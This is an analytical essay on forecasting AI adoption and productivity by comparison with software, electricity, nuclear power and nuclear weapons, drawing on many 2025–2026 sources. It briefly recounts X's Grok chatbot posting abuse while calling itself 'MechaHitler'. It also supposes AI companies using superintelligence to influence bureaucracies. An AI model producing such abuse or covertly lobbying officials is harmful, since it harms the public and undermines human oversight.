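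Companies' spending on AI is already growing in a way that software budgets rarely do. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026. This measure compares existing customers' current spending with their earlier spending, normally from a year before, so they were spending about nine times as much. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over twelve months. Many had started with small trials, so the ninefold increase looks more dramatic than it is, and it can't continue for long. The figures also don't separate agents from chatbots. But a company that buys one software licence for each employee would have to hire a great many people to increase its spending ninefold.

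The Straits Times likewise links OpenAI's faster growth to its focus on agents that automate customers' work, and to new models and lower prices.

The effect on speed is less clear. Workers had to learn to use each new program, while a manager can give an agent instructions in ordinary English. An agent can also operate the programs a company already has, so the company may not need to replace them. In these respects, a forecast based on software's history could underestimate how quickly AI will take effect.

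But an agent has to get many steps right. If a job takes 20 steps and the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right, it will finish without an error only 67% of the time, assuming errors are independent and it can't correct them. Good agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true figure should be higher. Someone still has to decide what the agent may do without permission, because a worker can ignore a chatbot's answer but may not get the chance to stop an agent from, for example, paying a bill.

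Software is still a good comparison for both the speed and size of the effects of tools such as an AI spelling checker or a code editor that suggests the next line. The comparison gets worse as firms hand over whole tasks to AI, and it would be of little use if agents replaced labour across the economy.

### Checking

The economist Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, thinks even the comparison with computers overstates how much AI will raise productivity. In his account, computers raised productivity because people could replace a slow method with a fast one and trust the result. A researcher who found an article online got the same article that was on the library shelf. A spreadsheet could repeat a mistake in the numbers someone typed in, but it did not add arithmetic errors of its own.

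AI produces the writing, code or analysis itself, and can make plausible mistakes. Someone accountable for the work therefore has to check it, which takes time and often the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this the "verification tax". The gain from AI is the time it saves in drafting minus the time people spend checking the draft.

His most vivid example is a motion that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, filed in a Manhattan bankruptcy court in spring 2026. The motion contained citations that AI had made up. The firm's own review missed them, and the opposing lawyers found them.

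The amount of extra work AI creates depends on the task. In a large study of customer support, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%, with much larger gains for new workers. The questions were fairly standard, so workers could judge the answers easily. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers working on their own software projects took about 19% longer when they could use AI. They spent much of their time prompting, waiting, and reviewing and correcting the results.

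Frey also points out that American output per hour grew by only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025, far below its pace in the computer boom. The figure comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that adjusts for how hard firms were using their workers and machines. Such an early figure is weak evidence, though, because of the J-curve.

An obvious objection is that his evidence on individual tasks is old. The programmers in METR's trial used tools from early 2025, and the customer-support assistant was older still. Models have improved so much since then that the 19% slowdown no longer applies. The objection isn't decisive, because people could still have a great deal to check even with better models.

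A stronger reply is that companies do not have to check everything by hand. Programmers can run automatic tests on code. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm every step of an argument, so a person only has to confirm that the theorem is the right one. Kelly and colleagues cite formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Experts could hardly keep up with AI's output in these fields if they had to read every line.

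Companies can also check AI's work less as it becomes more reliable. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. With AI, the person spends 5 minutes giving instructions and 15 minutes checking the result, and redoes the whole task if it is wrong. If AI is wrong 20% of the time, the task takes an average of 5 + 15 + 12 = 32 minutes. If it is wrong 4% of the time, the average falls to about 22 minutes. Even if AI is never wrong, the task still takes 20 minutes if the person keeps checking. This is the bottleneck Frey describes, and here it limits the gain to a threefold speedup.

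Whether to keep checking depends on what a mistake costs. Let *T* be the time needed to redo the task, *c* the time needed to check it, *e* the chance of an error, and *L* the cost of an error that gets through, measured in working time. If a check catches every error, checking costs *c* + *eT* on average, and not checking costs *eL*. Checking is worthwhile only if

*L* > *T* + *c*/*e*

With an error rate of 20%, the company should check whenever an undetected mistake would do damage worth more than 135 minutes of work. With an error rate of 4%, the threshold rises to 435 minutes, or more than seven hours. A mistake in an internal memo rarely does that much damage, so the company could stop checking memos, or check only a few. An invented citation in a bankruptcy case can do far more damage, so lawyers will keep checking.

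Some of this checking also predates AI. Senior lawyers already reviewed junior lawyers' work, so only the additional review counts against AI.

The reply is convincing for code with good tests, routine correspondence and other work where errors do little harm or are easy to find. For these tasks, software's record of fast gains is a reasonable guide. It is a much weaker guide for a medical diagnosis or a bridge design, where no automatic test can show whether the answer is right and a single error may do more harm than all the time saved is worth. Frey accepts that AI can speed up work that is easy to test, so the disagreement is largely about how much of the economy consists of such work and how fast that share can grow.

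He expects it to grow slowly. Firms will need records of what their agents did, and courts, insurers and regulators will have to agree on how much checking is enough. He also warns that firms may hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI can write first drafts, and later have too few experts to check them. If he is right, forecasters can use software to estimate how quickly people will start using AI, but should use electricity to estimate the delay before productivity rises.

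## Testing the comparison with nuclear energy

People draw two different forecasts about AI from nuclear energy. One is that cost, regulation and fear will hold AI back despite its promise, as they did nuclear power. The other is that governments will take control of AI and sign treaties to limit it because it is so dangerous, as they did with nuclear weapons. The two need separate tests, because the considerations that led governments to limit bombs don't arise when an electricity company chooses between a reactor and a gas plant.

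### The forecasts for 2000

In 1974 official forecasters expected nuclear power to dominate new electricity supply by the end of the century. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* collected projections from the US Atomic Energy Commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The table compares these projections with the capacity running in 2000. The data for 2000 come from the IAEA for the world and from the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* for the United States. A large reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt (GW).

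| Forecast made in 1974 | Forecast for 2000, GW | Actual, GW | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, United States | 850–1,400 | 98 | 8.7–14.3 |
| Atomic Energy Commission, world | 2,450–3,950 | 351 | 7.0–11.3 |
| IAEA, world, most likely | 3,600 | 351 | 10.3 |
| IAEA, world, maximum | 5,300 | 351 | 15.1 |

World capacity has hardly grown since. Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* (2025) puts it at 377 GW at the end of 2024.

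The forecasters expected growth to slow. Nuclear capacity grew by about 36% a year between 1970 and 1975, and the IAEA's most likely figure required only 16% a year after that. Actual growth was 5.5% a year. A forecast of AI's spread that assumes half the current growth rate could therefore still be wrong by a factor of ten.

Forecasts over shorter periods also failed. In 1962, when the United States had only nine working reactors, American forecasters expected the country to have 40 GW of nuclear capacity by 1980. By 1970 they had raised the forecast for 1980 to 150 GW, and by 1974 they had cut it to 102 GW. The actual figure was 52 GW, so the oldest forecast was the closest. Reactors took so long to build that by 1974 utilities must already have ordered most of the plants they expected to run by 1980. The error in the 1974 forecast therefore came mainly from delays and cancellations.

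Over the longer period, forecasters also overestimated demand for electricity, which they had expected to keep growing by 7% to 8% a year in industrial countries. If American utilities had built the 850 GW in the commission's lowest forecast and run the reactors at 70% of full output, as Goodman and Krymm assumed, the reactors would have generated about 5,200 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000. The country generated only about 3,800 billion that year from all sources, so the forecast would have been too high even if nuclear power had supplied all of its electricity.

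A similar check is useful for AI. If a forecast implies that companies will spend more on AI than they now spend on the work it would do, the forecaster should be able to say what additional work those companies will want done.

Later forecasters made the opposite mistake and predicted too little nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International reports that even in 1999, official American projections for 2000 were too low. The use of existing reactors kept intensifying after adoption had stopped. Between 1990 and 2000, American nuclear capacity fell slightly, but the reactors generated 31% more electricity because they spent much less time shut down.

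### Rising costs

Forecasters usually expect a technology to get cheaper as companies gain experience with it. The standard formula is

*C* = *C*₁*x*^(−*b*)

Here *x* is the total capacity built so far, *C* is the cost of the next unit of capacity, and *C*₁ is the cost when *x* equals 1. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). One set of guidelines for new reactor designs assumes that each doubling cuts costs by 6%, so 2^(−*b*) is 0.94.

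*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that each doubling multiplied costs by about 2.15. After three doublings, a plant that first cost $1 billion would cost $830 million under the guidelines but $9.9 billion at the historical rate.

Costs rose even within each of the four standard designs that American utilities built most, so constant changes in reactor design do not explain the increase. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. For one common design, 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings. According to a government cost database, new safety rules were one cause, because engineers had to redesign plants already under construction and builders had to redo finished work.

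The cost of the containment building, which surrounds the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of the rise. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that labour productivity at recent plants was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

France avoided many of the American problems, but its costs still rose. It built 58 reactors of a few standard types under central direction and stable rules, and they came to supply almost 80% of its electricity, according to Grubler (2009), *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*. The inflation-adjusted cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first generation of reactors and the last. Average construction time doubled from 63 months to 126. Grubler attributes much of this to the move from a proven American design to larger and more complex French ones.

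Grubler's estimate may be too high. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) used cost data that the French state auditor published in 2012 and concluded that earlier studies had overestimated how much costs had risen. It also found that builders did learn when they repeated a reactor of the same size and type.

The widest study, the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), covers 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those built. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus describe the United States as an outlier and conclude that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Costs rose much more slowly in several other countries and fell steadily in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs the plants.

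Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, objected that the study uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction, a large expense for slow projects. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion before interest and its owner borrows the money evenly over the construction period at 8% a year. The total is about $6.1 billion if construction takes five years and $7.7 billion if it takes ten. Koomey and colleagues also argued that the French auditor's figures left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs, an objection that would apply equally to Escobar-Rangel and Lévêque. South Korea was the only country in the study whose costs clearly fell in the modern era, and its figures came from its own nuclear utility and had not been independently audited.

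These objections show that cost increases were common, but not that they were unavoidable. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that construction costs in China had halved by the early 2000s and stayed roughly stable afterwards. They credit domestic suppliers, steady regulation and cheap state finance. Chinese companies usually finish a reactor in five or six years, about half the time it takes in France or the United States. Liu and colleagues also use overnight costs, but adding interest would probably favour China because its projects are so much faster.

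### Accidents and substitutes

The decline of nuclear power began before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which is the best-known explanation for it. American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, and they placed their last order of the century in 1978. They eventually cancelled 124 orders, 53 of them before 1979.

The accident still made matters worse. Lovering and colleagues found that costs and building times rose sharply for plants under construction at the time, and their critics agree that it led to stricter regulation and longer delays. But utilities finished many of those plants, and the number of working American reactors rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 renewed public fear in many countries.

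Nuclear power was also easy to replace. Electricity from a reactor has the same uses as electricity from a gas plant, so utilities could switch to whichever was cheaper. In the mid-1970s Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear fuel to cost at most a quarter as much as the oil needed to generate the same electricity. That advantage shrank when oil prices fell, and by 2020 cheap natural gas and renewable power had put some American reactors at risk of closing early.

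### How AI differs from a reactor

Nuclear power is a very poor comparison for the first use of AI, because trying AI requires a much smaller commitment. A utility that wanted nuclear power usually had to commit billions of dollars to a plant that would produce nothing for years. A law firm can buy a single AI subscription and cancel it the next month, and if its trial fails, that does not stop other firms from trying AI.

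Koomey and colleagues contrast reactors, which workers assemble on site, with solar panels and wind turbines, which have become much cheaper through mass production. Computer chips have also become much cheaper this way, but a data centre is partly a large construction project that needs land, cooling and a grid connection. AI's computing could therefore keep getting cheaper while the buildings and power supply become more expensive. The effect on the price of an AI's answer depends on which makes up more of the cost.

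The number of uses matters too. Operators of civilian reactors sell almost nothing except electricity, mostly to utilities, so a cheaper source of electricity threatens their whole market. Hundreds of millions of people use AI for very different things. If ordinary software is cheaper for sorting invoices, people can still use AI to write code or translate letters. An AI company may fail if its customers switch to a rival's model, but those customers are still using AI.

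AI accidents are also harder to see than nuclear ones. A meltdown happens at a known place and time, and people can measure the radiation. Many AI failures, such as unfair loan decisions or wrong medical advice, are scattered, and the people affected may never learn that AI was involved. AI is therefore less likely than nuclear power to provoke a sudden political reaction, unless it causes an obvious disaster. For the same reason, officials may take years to notice serious harm. Once they do, a developer can sometimes correct a model for every customer within days, whereas a utility may have to rebuild part of a reactor.

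### Public opposition and the law

The comparison is much better for data centres. Nuclear energy and AI both depend on large, expensive sites that supply or use enormous amounts of power, and on a few companies that can provide the main equipment. Électricité de France, the French state utility, kept ordering reactors after growth in demand had slowed, and by the end of the 1980s it had too much capacity and debts of about 230 billion francs. Anthropic's long-term computing commitments expose it to a similar risk.

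In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear plant. The Decoder's *Americans would rather live next to a nuclear plant* reports that opposition to a local nuclear plant has not exceeded 63% since 2001. Opponents of data centres cited water and energy use, pollution and higher electricity bills. Someone can hold these objections and still use a chatbot every day, so the poll is weak evidence that people will refuse to use AI.

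Opposition to data centres has quickly turned into policy. By early November, more than 300 local moratoriums on data centres were in force across 45 states (Hunter 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). In that month's elections, voters were on track to approve 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting or banning them (Merino 2026, *Anti-data center ballot measures on track to go 40-1*). State legislators have also become less welcoming. Incentives for developers featured in about 11% of recent bills on data centres, compared with 32% in an earlier review (Bernard 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*).

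There are three reasons to doubt that this will stop the construction of data centres. The United States has more than 30,000 counties, cities and townships, so 300 moratoriums cover only about 1% of them, although some of the others lack enough power for a data centre. Moratoriums most commonly last one year, often to give officials time to write rules. And most politicians who want restrictions do not want a ban. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) examined the positions of 393 winning candidates for Congress and found that 62% supported regulation or conditions, while 16% supported a ban or moratorium.

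Local governments passed 73 of the moratoriums in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, so many will expire in the summer of 2027. If most of those governments renew them, the comparison with nuclear power will look stronger. If they replace the moratoriums with rules on noise, water and electricity bills, data centres will probably cost more, but developers will keep building them.

Even a complete halt to new sites would not stop AI from spreading. American reactors produced far more electricity in the 1990s without any increase in capacity, and AI companies could similarly get more computing from existing buildings by installing better chips. They could also serve American customers from abroad. The halt would mainly affect heavy use, because a shortage of computing raises its price.

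Laws on AI models are much weaker than nuclear regulation. American utilities needed a permit to start building a reactor and a licence to run it. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes laws in California and New York that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

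Publishing, reporting and auditing cost much less than waiting years for a licence. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. These laws are therefore unlikely to slow AI's spread much by themselves. They could still lead to stricter regulation, because officials could later use information from audits to set binding limits. American nuclear regulation also became much stricter over time, and it raised costs most when rules changed while plants were under construction.

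So far, data centres face opposition similar to that faced by nuclear plants, but the use of AI is not regulated nearly as heavily as nuclear power. A forecaster could reasonably use the history of nuclear power to estimate delays and extra costs for data centres, but should not use it to predict how many people will use AI.

### The weapons comparison

In May 2023 hundreds of prominent AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people go further and expect AI to become a decisive weapon. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a sceptical account of such fears, quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that artificial general intelligence will "provide a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". If he is right, governments would have strong reasons to take control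 of it, as they did with the atomic bomb.

The comparison can also support the case for cooperation. The NonZero Newsletter describes two ways AI could harm both the United States and China. A terrorist group could obtain AI hackers that copy themselves and spread across borders, or one government could mistake a computer failure for an attack and retaliate. Since both countries would lose, both should want an agreement. Cold War strategists used similar reasoning about nuclear war.

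Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* (2026) reaches a different conclusion from the same comparison. It argues against giving up superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, because abolishing nuclear weapons would also be dangerous. Forecasters therefore cannot predict from the weapons comparison alone whether governments will race, negotiate or do both. They also need evidence about what each government wants.

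Amar Bhidé, a professor at Columbia University, rejects the comparison in *The Boring Truth About AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024). He argues that most important technologies develop gradually through the work of many independent people and companies, and that nobody can direct the process from above. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was an exception because it had an urgent military purpose. Developers have worked on AI for more than seventy years and have put it into cameras, cars and search engines. Bhidé points out that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion forty years after an IBM researcher wrote the company's first chess program. He would let AI, and the law and regulation around it, develop in the usual decentralised way.

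Some of Bhidé's evidence is out of date. He wrote that language models made him less productive because checking their answers took so long, but models have improved enormously since then. His point about AI's origins is stronger. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) likewise observes that most of AI's impressive applications came from business, and that armies may lack the plentiful data that make it work there. The American government owned the bomb from the start, but a government that wanted exclusive control of AI would have to take it from companies and their customers.

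But a gradual, commercial history does not rule out state control later. Physicists studied the atom openly for decades before the Manhattan Project. A handful of companies also make the most capable AI models, and a government could regulate or take over those companies far more easily than it could control everyone who uses AI in a camera or a car. Bhidé's argument is therefore more convincing for AI as a whole than for the most advanced models.

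Controlling those models would be harder than controlling bombs, mainly because software is easy to copy. A country that steals a bomb design still has to obtain enriched uranium or plutonium for each bomb. Someone who steals a trained model has the finished product and can make any number of copies, although running them takes chips.

Advocates of AI treaties often suggest controlling advanced chips the way governments control fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The idea has some merit because few companies can make the chips, and the largest data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips at such a site much as IAEA inspectors account for uranium.

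However, businesses buy advanced chips in huge numbers for ordinary work, while very few organisations have any use for weapons-grade uranium. Limits on chips also weaken with time. Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to train a model on more than 100,000 chips of the current type. If better chips and methods halve the number needed for a given capability every year, about 3,100 chips will be enough after five years. The minimum amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not shrunk nearly that fast. A chip treaty would therefore need regular revision, and inspectors would eventually have to find much smaller sites.

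The history of nuclear treaties is also less encouraging than advocates sometimes assume. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, a year after it used the first bombs, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Governments reached even these limits with the help of clear evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas they are still arguing about what the most dangerous AI could do.

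*Today's AI Threat*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, suggests that AI's dangers are more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the long period of cold and famine that could follow a nuclear war as smoke blocked the sun. The article warns that treating AI as a sudden, all-or-nothing threat could encourage the kind of thinking that made the nuclear arms race dangerous. If the harm from AI does build up slowly, climate agreements may be a better guide to international action than arms control, because governments would have to act on forecasts before most of the damage occurred.

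## Judging whether AI can avoid the usual delays in adoption

Factories took decades to benefit from electricity, and utilities waited years for each nuclear plant. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to face similar delays. In July 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people are already getting around these delays.

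### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor called slow change their median outcome but did not attach probabilities to it. They argued that a new method has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit, before it changes the economy. They did not predict that AI research would stall.

In his slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan calls the stages methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Herding slows the development of methods because researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others, as they neglected neural networks for decades.

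Products take time to develop because a model that can do a task may not do it reliably. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Developers also often have to learn from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* repeats the essay's comparison between self-driving cars and AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took about two decades because their developers had to collect experience on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

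Early adoption depends on how fast people learn what a tool does well and where it fails. Adaptation is even slower, because organisations, laws and professional norms have to change. Narayanan gave O'Reilly, a technology publisher, an example from business software. Today a supplier writes one program, and thousands of client companies adjust their work to fit it. If AI could write such software from a prompt, developers could work out each client's needs and generate a program to match. He expects that change to take decades, however fast AI improves.

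Although an AI could interview thousands of clients at once, which no team of developers can do, each client's sales and finance departments would still have to agree on what the new program should do.

### Where errors are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly in work where an error can do serious harm. In earlier research, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

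They attribute much of this lag to safety, because complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they may be used. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies record systems to hospitals, found the tool accurate in its own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

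Even a modest rate of false alarms can make such a tool useless. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the tool flags a third of them and a tenth of the others. Doctors will get about 112 alerts, and 95 of them will be false.

Epic's failure is a good reason for hospitals to be cautious, but it is weak evidence that they are cautious, because they were already using the tool when its faults came to light. Another explanation for the results of the survey of 50 uses is that complex models may predict a person's future hardly any better than simple ones, which would leave little reason to switch.

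Developers have since tried to reduce false alarms. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) describes a newer model from the University of California San Diego that tracks more than 150 variables per patient. But a better model does not make hospitals' records compatible. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Promise, Pitfalls, and Protection* (2026) reports that incompatible data and differences in how hospitals work still hold back tools that predict infections, even though the share of physicians using AI rose from 38% to 66%.

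Other dangerous work may be changing faster. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, the danger of serious errors does not guarantee slow adoption. But the risk depends on the task, and a power company takes a far smaller one when it uses AI to forecast demand than when it lets AI open and close switches.

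### The November 2026 statement

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress will, and they expect AI to keep improving quickly. They set out these views in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they announced a new research organisation called STABL. None of their four main theses gives a timescale in years.

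The statement treats bottlenecks differently than the 2025 essay does. One objection to the claim that AI will soon cure most diseases is that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but call this only the "starting point" of the analysis. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor used self-driving cars to illustrate how safety rightly slows a technology down. The new statement says the cars are safer than human drivers and cites resistance to them as an example of people defending the status quo. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed recursive self-improvement in 2025, but Kapoor and colleagues have since made it a main subject of research.

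This makes the position more reasonable but harder to turn into a date. If a government can shorten drug trials by changing its rules, a forecaster cannot assume that future trials will take as long as past ones. The forecaster also has to guess whether and when the rules will change, and reform has often been slow.

### Adoption without permission

The AI Futures Project thinks the sepsis tool is an older kind of AI. To use it, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the tool to its records and train its staff. A doctor who wants a language model's opinion can type in a treatment plan and ask whether anything is missing. A doctor near San Francisco who co-wrote the reply does this regularly, as do a growing number of his colleagues.

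The two sides cite very different figures for how many doctors use chatbots in clinical decisions. The reply mentions a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for this purpose. Two months later, in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The studies must have used different questions or sampled different doctors, and both are too old to establish how doctors use AI now. Neither shows doctors leaving the decision to a chatbot, so the reply is more convincing about doctors' access to chatbots than about how much authority they give them.

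The reply also argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative ones. In July 2025 the social network X updated its built-in AI, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly and restored it, and people went back to asking it questions. But a person who gets an offensive answer from Grok can close the page, so users' return to Grok doesn't help predict what a hospital will do after an AI harms a patient.

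Bold adopters also matter less for some forecasts, such as those of national productivity, than for others. If a tenth of equal-sized firms double their output per worker and the rest change nothing, overall output per worker rises by only 10%. National productivity can rise as quickly as the bold firms' only if other firms copy them or lose customers to them.

The AI Futures Project's scenario, however, depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, rather than by the economy as a whole. AI companies know the technology best and face few rules about using it in their own research. For government, the reply cites a survey in which 51% of employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million of contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. These examples support a forecast of fast change in research and military power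 much better than one of fast growth in national output, because a few organisations could transform AI research while most dentists and builders worked as before.

Finally, the reply compares AI to a human assistant. A lawyer already knows how to give work to a paralegal, and a politician knows how to use a staffer, so neither has to redesign the office to use AI. If so, AI could avoid the kind of reorganisation that delayed the benefits of electricity.

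The first electric motors were also easy to fit into factories, but they saved very little. An AI that drafts letters for an otherwise unchanged law office may likewise add little. The comparison fails if the AI can do most of a paralegal's job, because the office would then save a salary without redesigning anything. How much of the job AI can do therefore matters as much as how easily it fits in.

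### Obstacles outside the technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI lie outside the technology, so improving its technical design cannot remove them. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Better computers have been available for decades, so a lack of technical ability cannot be the main cause of the delay.

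They add that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the steps that AI can do, and that regulation often causes the delays that remain. Competition can also waste the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many motions, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

Better AI can sometimes shorten an outside delay, so the rejoinder is too strong if it means that this never happens. For example, a trial that compares a new drug with a placebo needs, by a standard rule of thumb, about 16/*d*² patients in each group, where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. If *d* is 0.2, each group needs about 400 patients. If AI finds a drug twice as effective, *d* is 0.4 and each group needs only about 100, which the hospital can recruit much sooner without any change in the rules for trials.

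If a drug trial has to show that patients live five years longer, doctors still have to wait to see whether they do. And a legislature would not change the law on drug approval just because a drug was better.

The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to develop superintelligence and use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. In that case, AI could help to overcome even political obstacles to its adoption. But this argument depends on AI already being extremely powerful, so it cannot explain fast adoption before AI reaches that point. Officials who dislike a proposal may also become more suspicious if they learn that an AI company used its own system to lobby them.

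### Instant availability

The main delay AI has avoided is the wait for access. This saves less time than the length of the old wait suggests, because people used to learn while they waited. Suppose a family in the 1990s waited six years for home internet to become affordable, and spent two of those years learning to use the internet at work. With instant access, the family would still have needed two years to learn, so it would have saved four years rather than six.

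In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change seems faster than it is because people now have to decide about each new AI feature as soon as they hear of it. They used to have years before they had to decide about a new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant deployment has made diffusion only slightly faster.

Comparisons with earlier technologies may underestimate how much immediate access speeds up the adoption of AI. When everyone gets a tool at once, users can share what they learn immediately, and a company can correct a confusing design within days. But fast access does not guarantee lasting use. Threads, a social app from Meta, gained its first users at least as fast as ChatGPT did, but was later described as "something of a dud".

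### Plain-language use

Because a language model accepts ordinary English, people need much less training to start using it, and a worker can try it without asking the IT department.

People still have to discover what to ask for. ChatGPT's "thinking" models went largely unused until GPT-5 began to select them automatically, even though users only had to pick a different model from a menu. Narayanan told O'Reilly that even among paying users, fewer than 7% had used them on a given day.

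The episode supports both sides. Habit slowed adoption of a useful capability for most of a year, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and then a change in the product got around the habit almost at once. Forecasters should be wary of treating learning as a fixed human limit when a designer can remove the need to learn.

Instructions in plain language are easy to write but hard to make precise. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that anyone who has paid an outside firm to develop software knows how hard it is to say exactly what you want. A manager who tells an AI agent to "deal with late payers" has to decide whether that includes a loyal customer of twenty years, even if the agent asks before acting.

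### AI that helps to install itself

Second Thoughts suggests that AI might not follow the historical pattern of slow adoption, because it might adapt itself to the job. People had to restructure jobs to suit earlier technologies, as when they redesigned factories around the electric motor. An AI agent can read a company's manuals, write code to connect itself to the company's records, and prepare training for the staff.

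AI companies' behaviour is some evidence that AI cannot avoid the usual delays in adoption. OpenAI employs "Forward Deployed Engineers" who help customers put its models to use. AI as Normal Technology reports that these engineers worked with the farm machinery company John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides. If the models could have installed themselves in 2025, OpenAI would have had little reason to pay engineers to install them.

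That evidence is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. The engineers may also have been doing one-time work to develop a product that OpenAI could then supply to other farmers with much less help. Engineering hours per new customer would be a better test. If they fall steadily while customers' projects remain equally difficult, AI is probably doing more of the installation.

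Even then, some of the work would remain. Suppose a company needs 100 working days to introduce an AI system:

| Work | Days without AI's help | Days with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting software and records | 40 | 4 |
| Finding out how staff really do the job | 20 | 10 |
| Getting approvals and deciding who is responsible for mistakes | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 54 |

AI makes the technical work ten times as fast, but the whole project still takes a little over half as long as before. Even if the first two kinds of work took no time, the company would need 40 days.

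Finding out how staff do the job can be difficult because much of what they know is not written down. An AI agent could learn some of it as a new employee does, by watching and asking. But employees who think the agent will replace them have a good reason not to teach it.

Organisations that want AI to spread quickly describe similar difficulties. EkStep Foundation's *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030* (2026) says that deploying AI at scale in the real world is expensive, complex and risky, and that success depends on much more than technology. It quotes the Indian technology entrepreneur Nandan Nilekani, who expects productivity to rise first for individuals, then for teams, then for organisations and finally for society, with the last step the hardest.

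### New firms built around AI

A new firm has no old process to replace. Factory owners kept their shafts and belts partly because they had already paid for them, but an insurer founded today can design its claims department around AI from the start. Second Thoughts suggests that such firms, or countries with little regulation, might out-compete cautious ones, and mentions Uber, which disregarded taxi laws. It does not measure how often this happens.

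New firms still take time to grow. If they start with 1% of a market and the ratio of their sales to older firms' sales rises by 30% a year, they will have half the market in about 17.5 years. If the ratio doubles every year, they will get there in less than seven. Because new firms start so small, they can transform an industry within a decade only if their advantage is very large or the older firms copy them.

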